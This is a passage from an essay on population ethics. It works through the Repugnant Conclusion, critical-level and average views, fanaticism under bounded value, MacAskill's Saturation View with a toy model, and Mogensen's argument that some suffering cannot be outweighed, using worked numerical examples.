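But Parfit also found a way to reach the conclusion without adding up welfare. His argument begins with a population A whose members all live very well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains that we get A+ from A by "mere addition", which means adding people whose lives are worth living but less good, without changing anyone else's life. It seems this can't make the outcome worse. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, turn the argument into a theorem and give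 a formula for how many people to add. Suppose that A has 10 billion people at welfare 100.

1. Add 990 billion people at welfare 1. Their lives are worth living and nobody else is affected, so the new world is better than A.
2. Share out the welfare equally. The total is 1,000 + 990 = 1,990 billion units among 1,000 billion people, so everyone now has 1.99. An equal distribution is at least as good as an unequal one with the same total.
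3. Raise everyone from 1.99 to 2. This benefits every single person, so it is an improvement.

If "better than" is transitive, a trillion people at level 2 are better than 10 billion at level 100. The same argument works for any other pair of positive levels, as long as we add enough people in the first step. To avoid the conclusion, we have to reject one of the steps or deny that "better than" is transitive.

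Blackorby and colleagues reject the first step because they think it rests on the idea that people who do not exist have interests. Someone who is alive can be glad to be alive, but nobody gains by coming into existence, because there was no one to be worse off before. They defend a positive critical level. If *c* is 2, A is worth 10 billion × 98 = 980 billion, and adding 990 billion people at 1 subtracts 990 billion. The trillion people at 2 have a total value of zero.

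The drawback is that a life can be good for the person who lives it and still make the world worse. If *c* is 2, each life at 1 counts as −1, so a large enough number of these mildly happy lives is worse than any given population of people in agony. Philosophers call this the Strong Sadistic Conclusion, and many find it harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. It is also unclear how we could know that *c* is 2 and not 1 or 20, whereas zero is the level at which a life is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

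The average view also blocks the argument at its first step, as *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013) notes, since adding the 990 billion people lowers the average from 100 to 1.99. But it also has the odd implications that one person at 101 is better than 10 billion people at 100, and that adding a billion people at 99 to those 10 billion makes things worse.

### People whom a choice does not affect

Suppose a couple is deciding whether to have a child whose welfare would be 6. On the average view, the child improves the world if the average welfare of everyone else who ever lives is 5, but makes it worse if that average is 8. The couple would therefore need to find out how well off the ancient Egyptians were, even though they can't affect them. Critics of the average view find this absurd.

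*Separability* is the principle that if a group of people exists and fares equally well whichever option we choose, that group should not affect which option is better. This principle excludes most of the alternatives to the total view. Suppose that adding one person at welfare level *c* to some population leaves its value unchanged. By separability, this must hold however many other people exist and however happy they are, so there is a single level *c* at which adding a person is neutral. Trade-offs between some people's welfare must likewise not depend on who else exists or how they fare, so each person makes a separate contribution to the population's value, and the contributions add up.

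Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson proved that, given some technical assumptions, only critical-level views are separable. The total view is the critical-level view with *c* = 0. Their result also allows us to transform each person's welfare before adding, so that a benefit can count for more if it goes to someone worse off. An earlier version in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) needs only the assumption that the welfare of the dead should not affect how we rank the options. This version also rules out giving people's welfare less weight because they live later.

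So anyone who rejects both the total view and a positive critical level has to let unaffected people matter in some way. The theorem shows what we have to give up, but how bad that would be is a question of value.

### Tiny chances of enormous populations

Adding without limit causes another problem when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose we can choose between 10 billion happy lives for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of 10<sup>20</sup> happy lives, with none otherwise. The expected number of happy lives is 10<sup>10</sup> for the first option and 10<sup>11</sup> for the second. Anyone who maximises the expected total must take the gamble, and will almost certainly end up with no happy lives. If the chance were a billion times smaller, a prize a billion times larger would make up for it. This willingness to give up a certain, very good outcome for any chance, however small, of a large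 enough prize is called *fanaticism*.

Putting an upper bound on value prevents a tiny chance of a huge prize from outweighing a good outcome that is certain. If no outcome can be worth more than *V*<sub>max</sub>, a chance *p* of any prize is worth at most *p* × *V*<sub>max</sub>. The certain outcome is therefore better whenever *p* is less than that outcome's value divided by *V*<sub>max</sub>. If the value of a total *T* is *T*/(*T* + 10 billion), the 10 billion certain lives are worth 0.5 and the gamble is worth less than a billionth.

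This works only if value has an upper limit. It isn't enough for growth to slow, as it does with a logarithm. Suppose a population of *T* happy lives is worth log<sub>10</sub>(1 + *T*). The certain option is then worth about 10, and a one-in-a-billion chance beats it if the prize is worth more than 10 billion. That requires a population whose size has about 10 billion digits. So a logarithm still leads to fanaticism, though the prizes have to be much larger.

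One argument against the bounded view proceeds by small steps. It starts with a guarantee of some very good outcome. A 99.9 per cent chance of ten times as much welfare seems better. A 99.8 per cent chance of a hundred times as much seems better again, and so on. After 50,000 such trades, we have about 2 chances in 10<sup>22</sup> of getting 10<sup>50,000</sup> times the original welfare. Each trade looked reasonable, and it seems arbitrary to refuse any particular one.

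Someone with a bounded view must refuse one of these trades, and we can calculate which. Under the formula *T*/(*T* + *K*), going from *T* to 10*T* while reducing the probability by 0.1 per cent of its current value is worthwhile only if *T* is below 899*K*. If *K* is 10 billion and we start from 10 billion lives, we accept three trades and refuse the fourth. A different *K* would move the stopping point, and nothing so far explains why it should be at the fourth trade.

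### Near-copies that add less and less

The *Saturation View*, which MacAskill developed with the philosopher Christian Tarsney, is partly an attempt to explain why value levels off. It starts from two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of people lead excellent lives that differ greatly from one another. In Homogeneity, the same number of people exist, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. MacAskill thinks Variety is better.

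If only people's welfare levels matter, and raising someone's welfare is an improvement, then Homogeneity is better than Variety. Suppose everyone in Variety were raised to the level of its best-off member, while their lives remained different. This would be good for nearly everyone and bad for nobody, so the result would be better than Variety. It would also have exactly the same welfare levels as Homogeneity, so the two would be equally good. A civilisation could face this choice if minds can run on computers, because it could look for the mind that produces the most welfare from a given amount of resources and fill every computer with copies of it.

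People may dislike Homogeneity only because variety is usually useful. A varied society learns more and is a hedge against our being wrong about what is good. Another reader objected that the copies would be worse off anyway, because their relationships with people who no longer exist would be fake or because their world would be boring. MacAskill accepts that variety is often useful but doesn't think this explains the whole intuition. Forethought's paper describes an experience more wonderful than any so far, but slightly less good than another that would take the same resources. A civilisation that maximised total welfare would produce the second over and over and never produce the first. The paper also compares experiences with works of art, since the first carving of Michelangelo's *David* seems to matter more than the thousandth replica.

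The Saturation View arranges all possible types of experience in a landscape, with similar types close together. Each good experience adds *intensity* at its own point and at points nearby, in proportion to its welfare. If *I*(*s*) is the intensity at point *s*, the value of all the good experiences in a world is

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*(*s*)) d*s*

Here *C*(*s*) is the most value that can come from *s*, and φ is a function that rises from 0 towards 1, quickly at first and then more slowly. MacAskill compares the landscape to a colour wheel with a tiny lamp behind each point. An experience sends current to a few neighbouring lamps, and each lamp's brightness can approach a limit but never reach it.

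A toy version of the model has nine types of experience, arranged in a three-by-three grid. The middle cell is for barely good experiences and the eight around it are for better ones. An experience of a better type spreads its welfare equally over its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A barely good experience affects only the middle cell. A cell with intensity *x* contributes *x*/(*x* + 1) to the value of the world.

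Suppose that all experiences are of the type in the middle of the top row. That cell touches five others, so the welfare spreads over six cells. The first six units of welfare put 1 in each of these cells, and the world is worth 6 × ½ = 3. Six more units put 2 in each, and the world is worth 6 × ⅔ = 4, so they add only 1. The value stays below 6 however many copies we add, because no welfare reaches the bottom row. If we instead divide the welfare equally among the eight better types, it reaches all nine cells and the value can approach 9.

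| Total welfare | Value if all of one type | Value if spread over eight types |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |

Sixty units of welfare spread across different types are already better than any amount of welfare of a single type. In the full theory, MacAskill wants one type to reach only a tiny part of the landscape, so identical lives would fall much further short of the maximum.

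The toy model also avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. Barely good experiences light only the middle cell, so even 10<sup>100</sup> of them are worth less than 1. The first step of the mere addition argument still holds, because adding these experiences to a world of excellent lives makes it slightly better. The second step fails because giving everyone an equal, low level of welfare would mean replacing the excellent types of experience with barely good ones, and eight of the nine cells could then lose most of their light.

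This depends on the assumption that barely good experiences cover only a small part of the landscape. MacAskill argues that some types of experience, such as creative insight, have no barely good form, but also allows that we may adopt the assumption for the sake of its results. The assumption does not help with lives that are full of joys and miseries and only just worth living on balance. Such lives can be as varied as we like, so a large enough number of them could still be better than a billion marvellous ones. MacAskill accepts this conclusion and doesn't find it repugnant.

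We could avoid this by counting whole lives instead of experiences, but then we might have to help a person with an unusual life before someone worse off whose life is ordinary.

The view also gives a reason to stop accepting gambles at some point in the chain. While many kinds of experience remain unexplored, ten times as much welfare can be nearly ten times as good. Once a good future would already contain almost all of these kinds, the next tenfold increase could add only near-copies, which are not worth even a small risk.

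### Better for nobody

The philosopher Elliott Thornley finds it obvious that Homogeneity is the better world. Moving from Homogeneity to Variety makes some particular people worse off and nobody better off. The universe becomes more varied, but no one in it benefits from that. Thornley cites Nick Bostrom's view that what matters about a utopia is how good it is to live in, not how interesting it is to look at.

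MacAskill, responding to such comments on a personal blog, accepts the description but denies that it refutes the view, which was always about the pattern of value in the world and not about what is good for each person. Anyone who thinks that nature, art or knowledge has value apart from its effect on people's welfare must also accept that a world can be better without being better for anyone. This is a fair reply to the charge that the view makes no sense, but it doesn't give Thornley any reason to care about the pattern.

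For that, MacAskill returns to variety within a life. Someone who chooses many different wonderful experiences over endless repetition of the best one makes some moments worse than they could have been. The person at one of those moments might complain, but we would answer that the life as a whole is richer. MacAskill suggests thinking of all beings as if they were parts of one collective person. The analogy seems weaker than MacAskill needs, because the person who chooses the varied life lives it and usually remembers some of its earlier parts, while nobody lives all the lives in Variety. Utilitarians have often said that the boundaries between people don't matter much morally, but those who support the total view conclude from this that every moment counts separately, and they don't need a collective person.

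Another reader of the newsletter complained that a single chocolate sweet could be worth more than bliss for any number of people, if the bliss were of a familiar kind and nobody had ever eaten a sweet. The toy model has this result. With 6,000 units of welfare of the top-row type, the six cells it reaches are worth 5.994 in total, so more welfare of that type can add at most 0.006. One experience of the type in the middle of the bottom row, with a welfare of 0.02, adds about 0.01.

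MacAskill answers that the effect should appear only at astronomical numbers. At first, an identical copy of a happy life would add almost as much value as the original. The function *x*/(*x* + 1) doesn't fit this because it starts to flatten immediately. Forethought suggests *x*/(1 + *x*<sup>*k*</sup>)<sup>1/*k*</sup>, which with *k* = 10 is still within about one part in 10,000 of a straight line when a cell is half full. This makes the problem of the sweet less urgent but does not remove it. The Repugnant Conclusion also needs astronomical numbers, and MacAskill still counts it against the total view.

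### Lives in distant galaxies

The Saturation View cannot be separable, because how varied a world is depends on how its members compare with one another. So the value of a happy life on Earth may depend on who lives in other galaxies. Critics object that this is strange, and that it leaves us with no idea what our actions are worth, because we know almost nothing about those galaxies.

MacAskill replies that other beings matter here only if their experiences are similar enough to ours to light the same part of the landscape. If two populations light different parts, their combined value is the sum of their separate values. If each type reaches only a tiny area, this will be true of most small populations, including us and the ancient Egyptians. MacAskill thinks that if trillions of perfect replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would be natural to consider that before making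 another.

The reply is weaker if the universe is infinite and varied enough to contain every possible experience infinitely often. Every kind of experience would then already contribute as much value as it can, and nothing we did could add more. Forethought concedes that our universe may be like this. One way to avoid the problem is to use *hyperreal* numbers, which include infinitely small quantities. Another happy life would then add an infinitely small amount of value, so we could still say that helping someone is better than not helping them. The total view also has trouble with an infinite universe, since adding a finite amount to an infinite sum leaves it unchanged.

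### How the size of the universe affects the other views

*Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) proves that if there are enough beings our choices don't affect, such as distant ones, people who hold average or variable-value views should usually choose as if they held a critical-level view.

The reason is easy to see for the average view. Suppose that *N* unaffected people have an average welfare of *z*, and we add *m* people with an average of *w*. The overall average changes by *m*(*w* − *z*)/(*N* + *m*). When *N* is much larger than *m*, this is nearly *m*(*w* − *z*)/*N*. Since *N* is the same whatever we do, we can compare options by *m*(*w* − *z*) alone, which is the critical-level formula with *z* as the critical level.

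An example adapted from theirs shows how few unaffected people it can take to change which option the average view favours. There are 10 billion people at welfare 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create a trillion more people at 1.5. If nobody else ever exists, the averages are 2 and about 1.495, so the average view favours helping the people who already exist. If there is also an unaffected population with an average welfare of zero, creating the trillion gives the higher average once that population exceeds about 3.4 billion.

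The real unaffected population is probably far larger than that. About 10<sup>11</sup> humans have ever lived. Tarsney and Thomas estimate very cautiously that 6.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, and they put the number of vertebrates over the last 500 million years at 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> or more. Even if we count small animals for less, by weighting the mammals by lifespan and number of cortical neurons, about 10<sup>13</sup> remain. There may also be civilisations elsewhere. If there are many, at least 99 per cent of them should be out of our reach, because the universe is at least a hundred times as large as the part we could ever reach.

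To see how much this matters, they consider 10 billion people at welfare 1 who could give up some of it to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, 10<sup>17</sup> more people will live at welfare 2. The unaffected population has an average welfare of zero, and the risk is initially one half. For each option, the table shows how much welfare it would be worth taking from each of the 10 billion people to reduce the risk by one in a million.

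| View | Size of unaffected population | Worthwhile sacrifice per person |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0 | 0.000002 |
| Average | 10<sup>13</sup> | 0.004 |
| Average | 10<sup>20</sup> | 20 |
| Critical-level, *c* = 0 | any | 20 |

A sacrifice of 20 is more than these people have, so the figure means that even a much smaller reduction in risk would justify a large sacrifice. With 10<sup>20</sup> beings in the background, the average view gives the size of the future as much importance as the total view does.

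On the average view, the level of welfare above which a new life improves the world is then largely a question of fact, since it depends on how well most of the other beings in the universe fare. That level may be close to zero or slightly below if these beings are mainly small wild animals, many of which die young, but it could be almost anything if they belong to advanced civilisations. If the background average is zero, a form of the Repugnant Conclusion returns, because adding enough barely happy people is then better than adding any given number of very happy ones. These facts affect the value of new lives in this way only if one has already judged that averages matter.

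Defenders of the average view might reply that we should consider only beings whom we can still affect. Tarsney and Thomas object that this gives up the idea of making the *world* better. This restriction can also lead agents with the same values to act against each other. Suppose an earlier agent creates either one person at 0, who dies before a later agent acts, or one person at −1, who is still alive when the later agent acts. The later agent creates either three people at 5 or one at 6. If the first person is at 0, the later agent ignores them because they have died, and creates the one at 6, for an overall average of 3. If the first person is at −1, the later agent counts them and creates the three at 5, which gives the higher average, 3.5. The earlier agent therefore creates the person at −1, although both agents would have preferred the person at 0 followed by the three at 5.

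Variable-value views converge in the same way, but how large the background population must be varies from view to view, because the factor for population size may level off at any point. The theorems cover only views that depend on welfare levels alone, so they don't apply to the Saturation View.

A similar argument affects bounded views. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that a short enough piece of a curve looks straight. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe is full of other civilisations, then everything humanity could do covers only a very short, nearly straight piece of the curve.

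With value again given by *T*/(*T* + *K*) and *K* at 10 billion, 10 billion certain happy lives are worth 0.5 if nobody else exists, and a one-in-100,000 chance of 10<sup>16</sup> happy lives is worth less than 0.00001. But if 10<sup>20</sup> happy lives already exist elsewhere, adding 10<sup>16</sup> more produces almost exactly a million times the gain from adding 10 billion, so the gamble is about ten times as good as the certain option. The bound still prevents fanaticism about prizes as large as the rest of the universe, but we could not win prizes that large.

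One could instead put the ceiling on the difference that humanity makes and ignore everyone else. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this has serious problems, including that it can favour an option that is worse for the universe by any reasonable standard. Suppose that other civilisations contain either no happy lives or 10 billion, with equal probability. Our first option adds 10 billion in either case, while our second adds 21 billion if the others have none and 1 billion if they have 10 billion. The universe then has an even chance of ending up with 10 or 20 billion happy lives under the first option and 11 or 21 billion under the second, which is clearly better. But if we value only our own contribution *d*, at *d*/(*d* + 10 billion), the first option has an expected value of 0.5 and the second about 0.38.

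## Setting large amounts of suffering against large amounts of happiness

Most of the populations in the last section contained only happy people. When a population also contains suffering, we need a rule for adding up the suffering and a rule for combining that total with the total happiness. The simplest choice is to give each total a constant weight and rank worlds by H − kS, as with Ann's group. Enough happiness can then make up for any amount of suffering, even if the happiness comes in very small portions.

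Suppose one world has 10 billion people at welfare 100, for a total of 1 trillion. Another has 10 billion people in agony at −1,000, for a total of −10 trillion, and some people at welfare 1. If there are more than 11 trillion of these barely happy people, the second world has the higher total. Arrhenius calls the general result the *Very Repugnant Conclusion* in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). For any population of excellent lives, and any number of terrible lives, there is a better population made up of those terrible lives and enough lives barely worth living.

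Arrhenius finds this much harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion, and suggests that someone might accept that conclusion and reject this one by giving suffering more moral weight. But a larger constant weight only raises the number of barely happy people required. If k is 1,000, the second world needs about 10 quadrillion of them to be better, instead of 11 trillion. To avoid ranking the second world higher, we have to limit how much value happiness can add, or hold that there is some suffering that no amount of happiness can compensate for. We could also deny that agony and mild contentment can be measured in the same unit, as the calculation assumes.

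Blocking it comes at a price. Arrhenius proves that no ranking of populations can satisfy a slightly stronger version of the requirement together with four other conditions, all of which look hard to deny:

- A perfectly equal population is better than another of the same size if everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other.
- Giving some fixed number of people excellent lives instead of barely good ones is worth making one other person slightly worse off.
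- Making one well-off person slightly worse off is worthwhile if it brings enough worse-off people up to nearly the same level.
- There is some number of miserable lives such that adding them is no better than adding any number of happy ones.

The total view satisfies all four conditions and implies the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The Saturation View avoids that conclusion but violates the condition about excellent lives, as MacAskill acknowledges in Forethought's paper. On this view, when a world's value is close to the ceiling, excellent lives of a familiar kind add almost no value, so no fixed number of them is always worth a small harm to someone else.

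### Subtracting before or after the curve

On a bounded view, it matters whether we subtract the bad from the good before or after applying *f*, the bounded function that levels off. Suppose a world contains an amount of good *G* and an amount of bad *B*. Under *joint aggregation*, we subtract first, so the world's value is *f*(*G* − *B*). Under *separate aggregation*, we apply *f* to each amount and then subtract, so the value is *f*(*G*) − *f*(*B*).

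In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a world with 10 units of good and 1 of bad to a world with 5 units of good and no bad. They leave the function general, so the results below use *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1).

| Method | 10 good, 1 bad | 5 good, 0 bad |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | 9/10 = 0.90 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Separate | 10/11 − 1/2 = 0.41 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

At five units of good the curve is nearly flat, so the next five add only 0.08, while the single unit of bad falls on the steep part and subtracts 0.5. Whether the two methods disagree depends on how soon the curve flattens. With *f*(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + *K*), they rank the worlds differently only if *K* is less than 5. If *K* is 10, separate aggregation also favours the world with more of both, with a score of 0.41 against 0.33.

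Moorhouse and MacAskill find separate aggregation more natural, but it implies that a tiny proportion of suffering can largely determine the value of a huge civilisation. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people living around one star. Suppose this utopia is worth 0.5, halfway to the ceiling of 1. Now suppose a civilisation fills 20 billion galaxies with 100 billion stars each, and uses one part in 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> of its resources, or one star system's worth, in ways that produce suffering. The happiness is worth almost exactly 1 and the suffering −0.5, so the whole civilisation is worth no more than the utopia around one star. If the share is ten times as large, the total drops to 0.09.

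This calculation assumes that a star system of suffering is as bad as a star system of happiness is good. If the suffering is ten times as bad, a tenth of a star system of it halves the civilisation's value.

If there is a limit to how much value happiness can add but no limit to how much suffering can subtract, a good world can become terrible just by gaining more people, even if the proportion of happy to miserable lives stays the same. Derek Parfit found this kind of result for the view that extra happy people add less and less value within any one period, while extra miserable people always count in full. He imagined a future in which nearly everyone lives very well and one person in ten billion has a life not worth living. On this view, the future would be very bad if all these people lived in one century, but very good if the same people were spread over ten billion centuries. Parfit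 called this the Absurd Conclusion. Beard and Kaczmarek, in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, point out that ignoring when people live does not remove the absurdity, because a mixture of lives that is good on one planet could still be bad on many planets.

For example, suppose that each planet has 10 billion happy people and one miserable person, that *K* is 10 billion lives, and that misery subtracts 1 for every 10 billion miserable lives, with no ceiling on the total subtracted.

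| Planets | Joint | Separate, both bounded | Separate, only happiness bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 billion | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 1 trillion | 1.00 | 0.01 | −99 |

The proportion of misery is the same in every row. Parfit responded by denying that the goodness of happy lives has an upper limit, but this denial makes the Repugnant Conclusion harder to avoid.

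Joint aggregation gives sensible results in this table but not when happiness and suffering nearly cancel. Suppose the common-sense utopia is worth 0.9. A million galaxies of happiness and a million galaxies of equally weighty suffering are together worth 0, the same as extinction. If we add one utopia around one star, the whole is worth 0.9 and counts as near-ideal, though it still contains a million galaxies of suffering. The total view also ranks this world above extinction, but only slightly, because one utopia adds little compared with what a million galaxies could achieve.

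The exchange rate between happiness and suffering would also have to be precise to about seventeen digits, and nobody thinks we can know it that precisely. A million galaxies have about 10<sup>17</sup> stars, so changing the weight of suffering by one part in 10<sup>17</sup> would be enough to cancel the added utopia.

A lower limit on value also causes problems. Suppose a world with far more suffering than happiness is worth −0.9, and the worst possible value is −1. A gamble offers an even chance of adding enough happiness to bring the world up to 0 or adding any amount of suffering. Its expected value is at least −0.5, which is better than −0.9, so on a jointly aggregating view we should take it. Without a lower limit, the worst future might be worth −10,000 while the best is worth 1. Extinction would then be better than continuing if the chance of the worst future were greater than about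 one in 10,000, even if the best future were otherwise certain.

### Suffering on the Saturation View

The Saturation View aggregates happiness and suffering separately. Miserable experiences produce negative intensity in their own part of the landscape, and we subtract the total negative illumination from the total positive illumination. The default is to treat both alike, but MacAskill also considers adding up suffering without a limit, or giving it a limit further from zero than the limit on happiness.

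One advantage of counting suffering in proportion to its amount is that a victim's agony never counts for less because others suffer in the same way. But MacAskill is somewhat inclined to think that variety makes suffering worse. He compares Diverse Hell, where everyone undergoes a different torture, with Uniform Hell, where everyone is a copy of the worst-off person in Diverse Hell. He thinks Diverse Hell is worse, though he is less confident about this than about the case of happiness. Traditional hells contain varied torments, which fits his view, but Sisyphus's punishment is terrible partly because it is always the same.

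A more serious problem with putting a ceiling on the value of happiness but not on the badness of suffering is fanaticism about preventing harm. Suppose we can choose between 10<sup>20</sup> miserable lives for certain and a gamble with a one-in-a-billion chance of 10<sup>30</sup> miserable lives and a blissful future otherwise. The expected number of miserable lives is 10<sup>20</sup> for the certain option and 10<sup>21</sup> for the gamble. If the numbers are large enough, the limited value of the bliss cannot make up the difference, so the view implies that we should choose the certain misery. It also implies a reversed form of the Very Repugnant Conclusion, in which an enormous amount of extreme suffering can be better than a far larger number of blissful lives accompanied by enough slightly bad lives.

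These results disappear if the disvalue of suffering also levels off, but then extra suffering can make almost no difference to the value of the world. MacAskill calls this the problem of *cheap suffering*. In the toy model with nine cells, suppose top-row suffering has already produced an intensity of 1,000 in each of the six cells it reaches. Any further amount of the same suffering can lower the value of the world by at most 0.006. A barely good experience with a welfare of 0.009 raises the value of the middle cell by about 0.0089. Adding that one experience together with a trillion more agonies of the same type therefore makes the world better.

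Setting the lower limit further from zero makes such cases rarer. If we multiply all negative illumination by 10, the worst possible world is worth −90 and the best is still worth 9. The extra agonies in the example could then subtract up to 0.06, which is more than the barely good experience adds. But if the intensity in the six cells were 10,000 instead of 1,000, adding both would be an improvement again. Moving the limit also means that some suffering is too great for any amount of happiness to outweigh. A negative intensity of only 1/9 in every cell would subtract 10 × 9 × 0.1 = 9, and happiness cannot make up for more than that. MacAskill is not sure whether this is a problem or an advantage.

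Rejecting the Saturation View is not enough to avoid giving added suffering almost no weight when a great deal already exists. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. An act would create one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion miserable lives if it is not. On any view that sets a lower limit on how bad a universe can be and maximises expected value, the act is worth doing if the existing suffering is great enough. We therefore have to accept this result, accept fanaticism about harm, or stop maximising expected value.

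MacAskill prefers the same remedy as for the chocolate sweet, a curve that stays almost straight until there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. But if the universe is infinite and already contains every kind of experience, the view implies that another century of factory farming would make the world at most infinitesimally worse. MacAskill considers very bad worlds the greatest difficulty for the view.

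### An argument that some suffering cannot be made up for

A *lexical threshold* is a depth of suffering that no amount of happiness can make up for. Some people find such a threshold obvious, and others find it absurd. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen derives one from premises that many people on both sides accept:

1. For any two populations, one is at least as good as the other. This is *completeness*.
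2. If X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z. This is *transitivity*.
3. Separability holds, so we can add the same people to both sides of a comparison without changing the result.
4. Some number of tortured lives, perhaps 10 billion, is worse than any number of lives that are almost but not quite worth living.
5. However many happy lives we add to a world, the addition makes it worse if we also add enough lives that are slightly bad.

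The argument first shows that even one tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad lives. If it were not, then by completeness one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say 1,000. By separability, two tortured lives would then be at least as good as one tortured life and 1,000 slightly bad ones, which would in turn be at least as good as 2,000 slightly bad ones. Repeating this reasoning would make 10 billion tortured lives at least as good as 10 trillion slightly bad lives, which contradicts the fourth premise.

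Suppose we add any number of happy lives to a world. By the fifth premise, there is some number of slightly bad lives that, if also added, would make the world worse than it was before the additions. Replacing those slightly bad lives with one tortured life would make it worse still. So adding the happy lives together with one tortured life makes the world worse, however numerous and happy the happy lives are.

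Mogensen's proof doesn't need a unit of happiness or suffering. It assumes only that we can order lives from worst to best and that there is a zero level, so most doubts about whether pains and pleasures share a scale don't undermine it. The argument still depends on where we set the zero and which lives count as only slightly bad. Someone who sets the zero low might regard a "slightly bad" life as quite miserable, and might then be less sure that 10 billion tortured lives are worse than any number of such lives.

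### Accepting the threshold

Mogensen thinks the worst consequence of accepting the conclusion is that it seems to make extinction desirable, because nothing else in the future could make up for even one future person's tortured life. One could avoid this by setting the threshold at suffering so extreme that perhaps nobody will ever reach it, or by appealing to other reasons for preserving humanity.

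In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's "The weight of suffering"*, Magnus Vinding argues that the threshold only concerns whether happiness can compensate for terrible lives. Someone who accepts it can also believe that killing, violated rights and frustrated wishes are comparably bad to those lives, so that a violent end to humanity would be worse than its survival. Facts about the future also matter, because humanity might soon abolish suffering or reduce the number of suffering wild animals. If sentient life died out and later evolved again, the result might be hundreds of millions of years of suffering that humans could have prevented.

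Vinding also asks whether extinction would be bad if it happened because everybody freely chose not to have children. He objects to Mogensen's phrase "disturbing implications", because denying the threshold has implications that others find equally disturbing. This is a fair complaint about the wording, but it does little to answer people who think that a future with one tortured life and a trillion wonderful ones would be well worth having. They disagree with the threshold itself, not only with what it might imply about extinction.

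Our intuitions about single victims are hard to interpret. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on keeping one child in misery in a cellar, and a few citizens leave when they learn of it. Jamie Mayerfeld uses a similar case from William James to support a threshold. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with those who leave because the city wrongs the child, especially since their leaving doesn't help the child. If the child lived in a distant country, and rescue would destroy the happiness of Omelas, Mogensen would no longer judge the happiness too little to justify leaving the child there. Mayerfeld's intuition stays the same even when the suffering is not a means to others' happiness.

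Vinding replies that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, so a threshold could lie at much worse suffering. He also thinks that asking whether to destroy a happy city brings in other bad things and biases us towards whatever already exists. A cleaner test would be to ask whether to create the city and the child if neither existed yet.

### Rejecting a premise

Mogensen can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity, and is reluctant to give up separability. Completeness is easier to doubt, since two populations might not be equally good even though neither is better. But the argument needs completeness only to show that a single tortured life can't be compensated for. Without it, the other premises still imply that *some* number of tortured lives can't be.

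Even if it took a very large number of tortured lives to be beyond compensation, we might still expect the future to contain that many. Newberry's estimate of the expected number of future people is 10<sup>28</sup> in Mogensen's paper, not the 10<sup>25</sup> in Southan's summary. If the threshold were 10 billion tortured lives, we would expect fewer than that only if each future person's chance of having such a life were below one in a billion billion.

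Someone who rejects the fourth premise can accept what Tim Mulgan calls the *Reverse Repugnant Conclusion*, the claim that a large enough number of lives almost worth living is worse than 10 billion lives of unrelieved agony. The total view implies this, and Blackorby and colleagues say they cannot see why it is repugnant. We might instead say that neither population is worse than the other. But Mogensen shows that if we drop completeness but keep the other premises, a future with enough tortured lives is still not better than immediate extinction, no matter how many blissful lives it contains.

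The fifth premise has attracted much less discussion. We can reject it by holding that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could cancel them. One theory of this kind represents each life by two numbers. The first is how well the life goes in deep and important respects, such as autonomy or meaning, and the second is how well it goes in trivial ones. We add up each number separately across lives and compare the second totals only if the first are equal. A meaningful life at (1, 0) and a quadrillion slightly bad lives at (0, −1) add up to (1, −10<sup>15</sup>), which is better than there being no lives at all. In *Totalism Without Repugnance*, Nebel develops a related theory that avoids both the Repugnant Conclusion and its counterpart for suffering.

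On the two-number theory, happiness could again make up for torture. If a tortured life has the value (−5, 0), six meaningful lives at (1, 0) more than compensate for it. But someone has to decide that torture is five times as bad as a meaningful life is good, so the theory requires an exchange rate, which Mogensen's proof does not.

Whether the fifth premise is true also affects how good the world is now. Mogensen mentions estimates of 10,000 trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. Many animals produce huge numbers of young that soon die, perhaps painfully. If an animal is barely conscious when it dies, its life may be only slightly bad. These animals might make the world bad overall if enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of good ones, but otherwise the best human lives might make it good.

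The Saturation View avoids Mogensen's conclusion if happiness and suffering have equal limits. It violates separability and, in the toy model, the fifth premise as well. Slightly bad experiences affect only the middle cell, so together they always subtract less than 1 from a world that may be worth nearly 9.

### Long sequences of slightly milder pains

Many people reject thresholds because of *sequence arguments*. *Clarifying lexical thresholds* (Vinding, 2020) adapts one from Tomasik. Suppose that burning at 500 °C for a day is worse than being uncomfortably hot at 50 °C for any length of time. Burning at 490 °C for 10 days seems worse than burning at 500 °C for one, and burning at 480 °C for 100 days seems worse still. After 45 such steps, we reach 50 °C for 10<sup>45</sup> days. If each step makes things worse, and "worse than" is transitive, then enough mild discomfort is worse than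 a day of burning, which contradicts the initial assumption.

The same reasoning casts doubt on the claim that happiness cannot make up for torture. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Against negative utilitarianism* starts from the premise that happiness can presumably make up for a mild headache. If it cannot make up for torture, then a series of pains that worsen in small steps from the headache to the torture seems to include two adjacent pains, almost equally bad, such that happiness can make up for one but not the other.

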